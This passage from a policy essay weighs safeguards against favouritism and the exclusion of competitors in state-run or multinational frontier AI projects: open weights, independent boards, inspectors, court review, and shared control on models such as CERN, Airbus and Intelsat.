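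Supporters of secrecy can fairly reply that a gene sequence is much less dangerous than the weights of a very capable model. If they are right about a particular model, the government shouldn't publish its weights. But the genome evidence suggests that secrecy has drawbacks, which its supporters should take into account. A laboratory that withholds a model's weights could still publish less dangerous results, such as safety tests and scientific data sets.

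### What kept a field open

In these fields too, ownership did not reliably predict whether a programme would shut out competitors. The Human Genome Project was public and helped its competitors, while Bell was private for almost all of its history and, with regulators' help, kept competitors out for decades. It mattered more whether competitors depended on the programme or its sponsors for permission or customers. Burleson could order companies to merge. NASA set the price that private rockets had to match, while the White House decided which rockets would carry government satellites. The genome project had no such power over its competitor Celera.

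The public genome project also had no reason to want such power, because it sold nothing and lost no income when Celera succeeded. The Shuttle needed cargo and Intelsat needed telephone calls, so a successful competitor made each harder to fund. A public AI laboratory that had to cover its costs from fees, or justify its budget by its number of users, would face the same temptation to shut out competitors. Grants would reduce that temptation, particularly if the laboratory published its weights and let others run them. But a free service would be harder to sustain for AI than for DNA data, because every answer uses compute.

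The closed periods also ended in different ways. Congress had tied the telephone takeover to the war, and by the summer of 1919 AT&T, the independents, state regulators and the unions all wanted it to end. The Shuttle policy had no such limit, and the government kept most of it in place until the Challenger disaster. The Bell and Intelsat monopolies lasted much longer, because regulators relied on Bell to keep service cheap and because Intelsat's members shared its income.

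## What rules could keep a state programme from favouring its friends?

The genome project's rule of rapid publication is one safeguard against favouritism. People who worry about state AI programmes have suggested many others, including independent boards and shared control with foreign governments. Each of these rules needs someone to enforce it, usually against the government that made it.

### Open weights

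A government that publishes its model's weights can't later cut off a critic's access, because it can't recall the copies. Nobody has to enforce this, which makes publication the most durable safeguard. But it covers only published models. Officials could still give their friends private access to the newest model while publishing last year's and calling the programme open.

Congress could close much of this gap by requiring the laboratory to publish a model within, say, 30 days of its first use by anyone outside the laboratory. A company that learned of earlier use by a competitor could then sue. Officials would want an exemption for dangerous models, which would sometimes be justified because terrorists can also download a published model. Whoever granted the exemptions would then decide how open the programme was.

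### Equal terms of access

If a model is too dangerous to publish, a rule could still require the programme to sell access to everyone at the same price and speed. This would bar officials from giving a supporter's hospital faster service than a critic's. A regulator would have to enforce the rule, because a hospital can't see how long others wait. The regulator would need a record of every request, and could open test accounts under different names to check that they got the same service.

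The easiest way for an official to get round the rule is to classify a favoured user as "critical", since most people would agree that critical services should go first when chips are short. A short public list of critical categories would leave less room for this than a general power to make exceptions.

### Several licensed sellers

If many companies could adapt and sell a single project's models, as Forethought suggests, a customer turned away by one seller could try another. Officials who wanted to punish a newspaper would then have to pressure every seller. They might succeed, because they would also decide which sellers kept their licences.

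How quickly officials can cut off a seller depends on where the model's weights are kept. If sellers reach the model through a government data centre, officials can cut one off in minutes. If each seller has its own copy, officials have to revoke its licence and then make it stop using the model. Belfield describes both arrangements, and compares the second to a central plant that supplies uranium to power stations. Inspectors would check that licence holders didn't copy the weights or adapt the model for dangerous purposes. But every extra copy is another target for spies, so a government that wanted an exclusive project for security reasons would probably choose the data centre.

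Fixed-term licences that only a court could end early would make the sellers more independent. But the sellers would still need the government's next model, and officials could make a seller that had annoyed them wait longest for it.

### An independent board

Hastings-Woodhouse has the most detailed plan for governing an exclusive American project from the inside, though the plan takes no position on whether the government should start one. Congress would pass an act creating a civilian-led board of technical experts, which could approve or forbid training larger models and using them in the project's own research. The board could also demand reports and would have the same access to data centres and staff as on-site contractors have.

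The main model for the AI board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. It has at most five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to one party, and all must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The energy department must respond to the nuclear board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding. Choosing the AI board's members would be harder, because researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic risks from AI.

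Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority for decisions that may be irreversible, such as starting to use a new model inside the project, and a simple majority for lesser ones. If a supermajority meant two-thirds, four of five members would have to agree, so three members from the president's party couldn't approve a new model on their own. But the suggested examples of lesser decisions include changes to reporting requirements, so those three members could vote to reduce what the whole board is told.

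The board would also do little about favouritism. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board as far as possible to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope. The board could stop a dangerous training run, but it could not intervene if the White House gave a safe model to the president's donors first. Congress would have to give this board, or a second one, authority over access.

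A president could also change the board's membership. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without accusing him of misconduct. Hastings-Woodhouse also uses that commission, whose decisions are binding, as a model for the board. Leaving seats empty is even easier. If the opposition's two seats were vacant, the president's three members could form a two-thirds majority by themselves, unless the law required four votes however many members were present.

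### Inspectors and dissenters

Many abuses would be discovered only if someone inside the programme looked for or reported them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue of 2008. Inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year through the secretary of defense. The secretary must publish each report within 60 days, except for material that would endanger security. An inspector with the programme's access records could quickly find out who had used a model early.

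Inspectors general are vulnerable as well. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that Trump had broken the law, but did not reinstate those who had sued, because he could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a formal way for staff to challenge decisions, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, hears the case and tries to resolve it. A representative can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous, and the employee can appeal. This process suits an engineer who thinks a test was inadequate. An engineer who saw the president's friends using a secret model would probably be better off using whistleblower law, which already covers "abuse of authority". But the law may not protect her career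 if she loses her security clearance and no other frontier laboratory exists.

Under the plan, any employee who feared an immediate danger could briefly stop a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people and finally the board. The president could order a halt alone. Halting the only project would do little to help the president's friends, so this power is less worrying than the power to choose who uses the model. Hastings-Woodhouse would also have planners prepare for an emergency shutdown or military intervention, if necessary, in case a group inside the project tried to seize power. These preparations might work against rogue engineers but would be unlikely to work against a president, who commands the military.

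### Published criteria and a separate regulator

When a government chooses contractors or early users, it can publish its criteria before anyone applies, and its scores and reasons afterwards. This makes it harder to pick a friend and invent reasons later. Most enforcement would come from losing applicants, who could protest to the Government Accountability Office or sue.

Officials can get round the rule by writing the criteria to fit a friend. They might demand five years' experience of running secret data centres, knowing that only one company has it. They can also leave the criteria vague. Critics accused South Korea's ministry of being vague about what counted as a Korean model. If officials had to publish draft criteria and answer objections before adopting them, other companies could point out both problems. Some criteria would have to stay secret for security reasons, so members of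 Congress with clearances would have to check those.

Giving licensing to a separate regulator would take away the power of the agency that runs the state's model to delay its competitors' licences. Congress made a similar split for nuclear power in 1974, when it separated development from regulation. An AI regulator set up this way would have no reason of its own to protect the state's model, but the president would still appoint the heads of both agencies and could pressure either.

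Hastings-Woodhouse recommends similar separations within a project. One group would estimate the project's risks and another would decide which to accept. An office separate from the builders would track China's progress, because the builders might exaggerate it to justify going faster. The builders could also use that exaggeration to argue that domestic competitors were dangerous and had to close, so this separation may do more to prevent the exclusion of competitors than Hastings-Woodhouse intended.

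### Court review

Companies can already ask a judge to overturn an unlawful order. But courts are slow, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

A better law would make officials give written reasons before they cut off a company. It could also let the company keep its chips or contracts until a judge had reviewed the case, perhaps within two weeks, unless the government showed an emergency. Congress would have to let competitors sue the state laboratory itself, since antitrust law doesn't apply to the federal government.

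A government determined to favour its friends would claim an emergency and classify its evidence. Judges can read secret evidence in private, but they would struggle to assess a claim about a model's abilities without independent experts with security clearances. They also can't review a favour that nobody knows about, so they depend on inspectors, access records and whistleblowers.

### Limits on the programme's own powers

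Forethought suggests restricting a single project's right to make money, buy advertising or invest in media companies, to stop it from turning a lead in AI into political influence. Auditors could enforce these limits by tracing the project's money, but a political fund that supported the president could buy the advertisements instead and use the project's model to help write them.

A limit on how many chips the state can claim would do more for competitors. In the earlier example of a country with 100 units of chips, the state's claim on 40 of them lengthened each lab's training run from nine months to 15. If the law let the state claim only 15 units, a run would take a little under 11 months. The limit would have to include chips that contractors used for the state, or the government could ask a friendly company to buy more.

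Congress could also give the programme an expiry date, so that it would end unless Congress voted to renew it. But a president whose party controlled Congress could probably get it renewed, and might get the other rules repealed at the same time.

### Sharing control with other countries

Several plans would give other countries some control over a frontier project, because a president can dismiss a board member but not a foreign leader. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty based on Intelsat, the satellite consortium.

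Two other plans are for countries that fear depending on the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that mid-sized powers pool their chips, researchers and data. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining existing national laboratories and companies into one business. Chatham House, a London research institute, has examined a more scientific project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

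| Plan | Voting | Funding | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | Washington probably decides after consulting the others | Governments, companies and investors | Members and partners, with the United States first |
| Forethought's treaty | By shares, with 52% for the United States | Members buy shares | Members, plus restricted access for countries that stop training frontier models |
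| Oxford blueprint | Left to the founders | Members give money, chips, data or staff | May depend on each member's contribution |
| Airbus for AI | Left to the founders | Governments, with income from sales | National bodies adapt the models and serve their own countries |
| CERN for AI | One vote per country, if it copies CERN | Governments | Mainly safety researchers |

Belfield considers equal votes, unanimous decisions and votes weighted by financial contribution, but expects Washington to reject them all for fear of being deadlocked or outvoted. He instead looks to the F-35 fighter programme, which had three tiers of foreign partners, reflecting how much each country paid. A country's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts its firms could bid for and when it got the aircraft. In an AI partnership, allies could object to a decision or leave, but leaving would be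 a weak threat once they had paid, because the data centres would be in the United States.

Forethought's proposed treaty would give US allies more power. It would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five other founders.

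The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, but choosing them isn't among the examples of major decisions. An American president might therefore be able to give all the work to a supporter's company. Allied governments might not object even if they had a vote. Japan, for example, has little reason to care which American lab gets the work. Shared control protects countries from one another much better than it protects a domestic company from its own government.

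The Airbus plan has a similar weakness. Each country would choose at least one national body, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, and might give it preferential access to public data and computing. Tan and colleagues want public benefits in return, but if France chose Mistral, other French start-ups would have to compete with a company that had the state's help and a share in an international project.

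### What CERN and Airbus show

CERN's voting rules make it hard for one country to take over. According to Chatham House, each member has one vote on the council, which decides by simple majority. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany provides about a fifth of members' contributions but has no more votes than Slovakia. The US government would be unlikely to accept such terms for a frontier AI project.

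CERN also shows how slow a joint project can be. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on its biggest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over about a decade. Physicists could wait because nobody else was building one, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. Chatham House points out that an AI project could add chips in stages and grow much faster. That would speed up construction, but members could still spend months arguing over who should pay for the next stage.

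Abecassis and colleagues would let appointed managers run the project without consulting members on every decision. Forethought would give the United States a majority, partly to speed up decisions. Both choices are sensible for a project that has to keep up with companies, but they give other members less chance to block favouritism.

Governments that pay for a joint project usually want some of the work for their own firms. CERN handles this fairly well, using a published formula that favours firms from countries that have received too few contracts but costs CERN very little. If such a firm bids within 20% of the lowest offer, it may get a chance to match that offer. For example, if Norway has received too few contracts and a Norwegian company asks €11.5 million to make magnets that a Swiss company offers for €10 million, the Norwegian company could win by cutting its price to €10 million.

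Airbus divided the work by country. France assembled the aircraft and made their electronics, Germany built the fuselages, Britain the wings and Spain the tails. Tan and colleagues credit this specialisation with making Airbus more efficient while preserving each country's industry. This also caused problems, because until 2001 the main partners both owned and supplied the consortium, so each had a reason to hide its real costs from the others. In 2006, wiring made in Hamburg didn't fit the A380 airliner being assembled in Toulouse, partly because the German and French teams had used different versions of the same design software. The aircraft was about two years late.

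Tan and colleagues want an AI company without permanent national quotas, run by managers who follow customers' needs instead of political favour. They would start with about four laboratories and plan in advance how to close the company if it missed its targets. These rules are good but may be hard to keep. Governments have less reason to pay if they are not guaranteed work, and a government whose laboratory is about to lose its role will probably threaten to leave.

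Airbus increased competition in the world market by giving airlines an alternative to Boeing, but it gradually absorbed most of Europe's makers of large airliners. An AI version of Airbus could likewise give the world another frontier developer while leaving each member country with fewer independent ones.

### Countries outside the club

A partnership of allied states still excludes everyone else. In its final stages, Belfield's partnership might buy all the most advanced chips for a time, so companies outside it could train only smaller models. China would remain shut out. Belfield hopes that inspections and shared safety information would reassure China, but they may do little to reassure a country that can't get the chips.

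Under Forethought's proposal, member countries would ban frontier training in their territory outside the project. Other countries would get benefits if they also banned it, including cheap but limited access to the models and part of a 10% shareholding. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. India or Brazil would therefore have to give up any frontier project of its own in exchange for a small share of this one. Forethought concedes that the group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join.

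The Oxford and Airbus plans would exclude fewer people, since neither forbids anyone to train a model. Companies in member countries would get better access than foreign ones, but a Brazilian company could still buy from the Americans or Chinese. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from the rest of the world. Agreement does seem hard to reach when a model is profitable and harmless, but it seems easier when one member's intelligence service says the model is dangerous.

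### Can rules replace competitors?

Forethought objects that safeguards for a single project depend on policy, which a government can change more easily than it can remove competition. Its researchers haven't seen a plan they consider close to strong enough.

The best reply is that some safeguards are physical. Forethought's proposed treaty would require, if the technology allowed it, that the model's weights be encrypted and divided among the founding countries, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. An American president who wanted to take over the project couldn't simply repeal these arrangements, because other governments would hold the rest of the weights.

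These rules would not stop the United States from training a model alone. Half the computing would be there, so if a training run took four months on all the project's chips, Washington could disconnect the switches and repeat the run in about eight. The other members would probably notice and could stop supplying equipment for new chips, but the existing chips would keep working. Belfield describes chips that would prevent this by refusing to start a large training run until every member had approved it. The chips that frontier developers use do not yet have such controls, and a government might find a way to disable them.

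Supporters of a single project can also point out that competition depends on policy. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how easily officials can interrupt a private company's service, and a law could close every private lab. But Anthropic's customers could still use OpenAI's or Google's existing models. An exclusive project would have control over customers from the start. To get the same control, the government would have had to act against several rich companies at once, each with lawyers and millions of users.

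Forethought is therefore probably right that rules are a poor substitute for competitors, at least until the physical safeguards exist and have survived a serious attempt to break them. The objection is much weaker against a public option, because its customers can switch to another provider if its rules fail.
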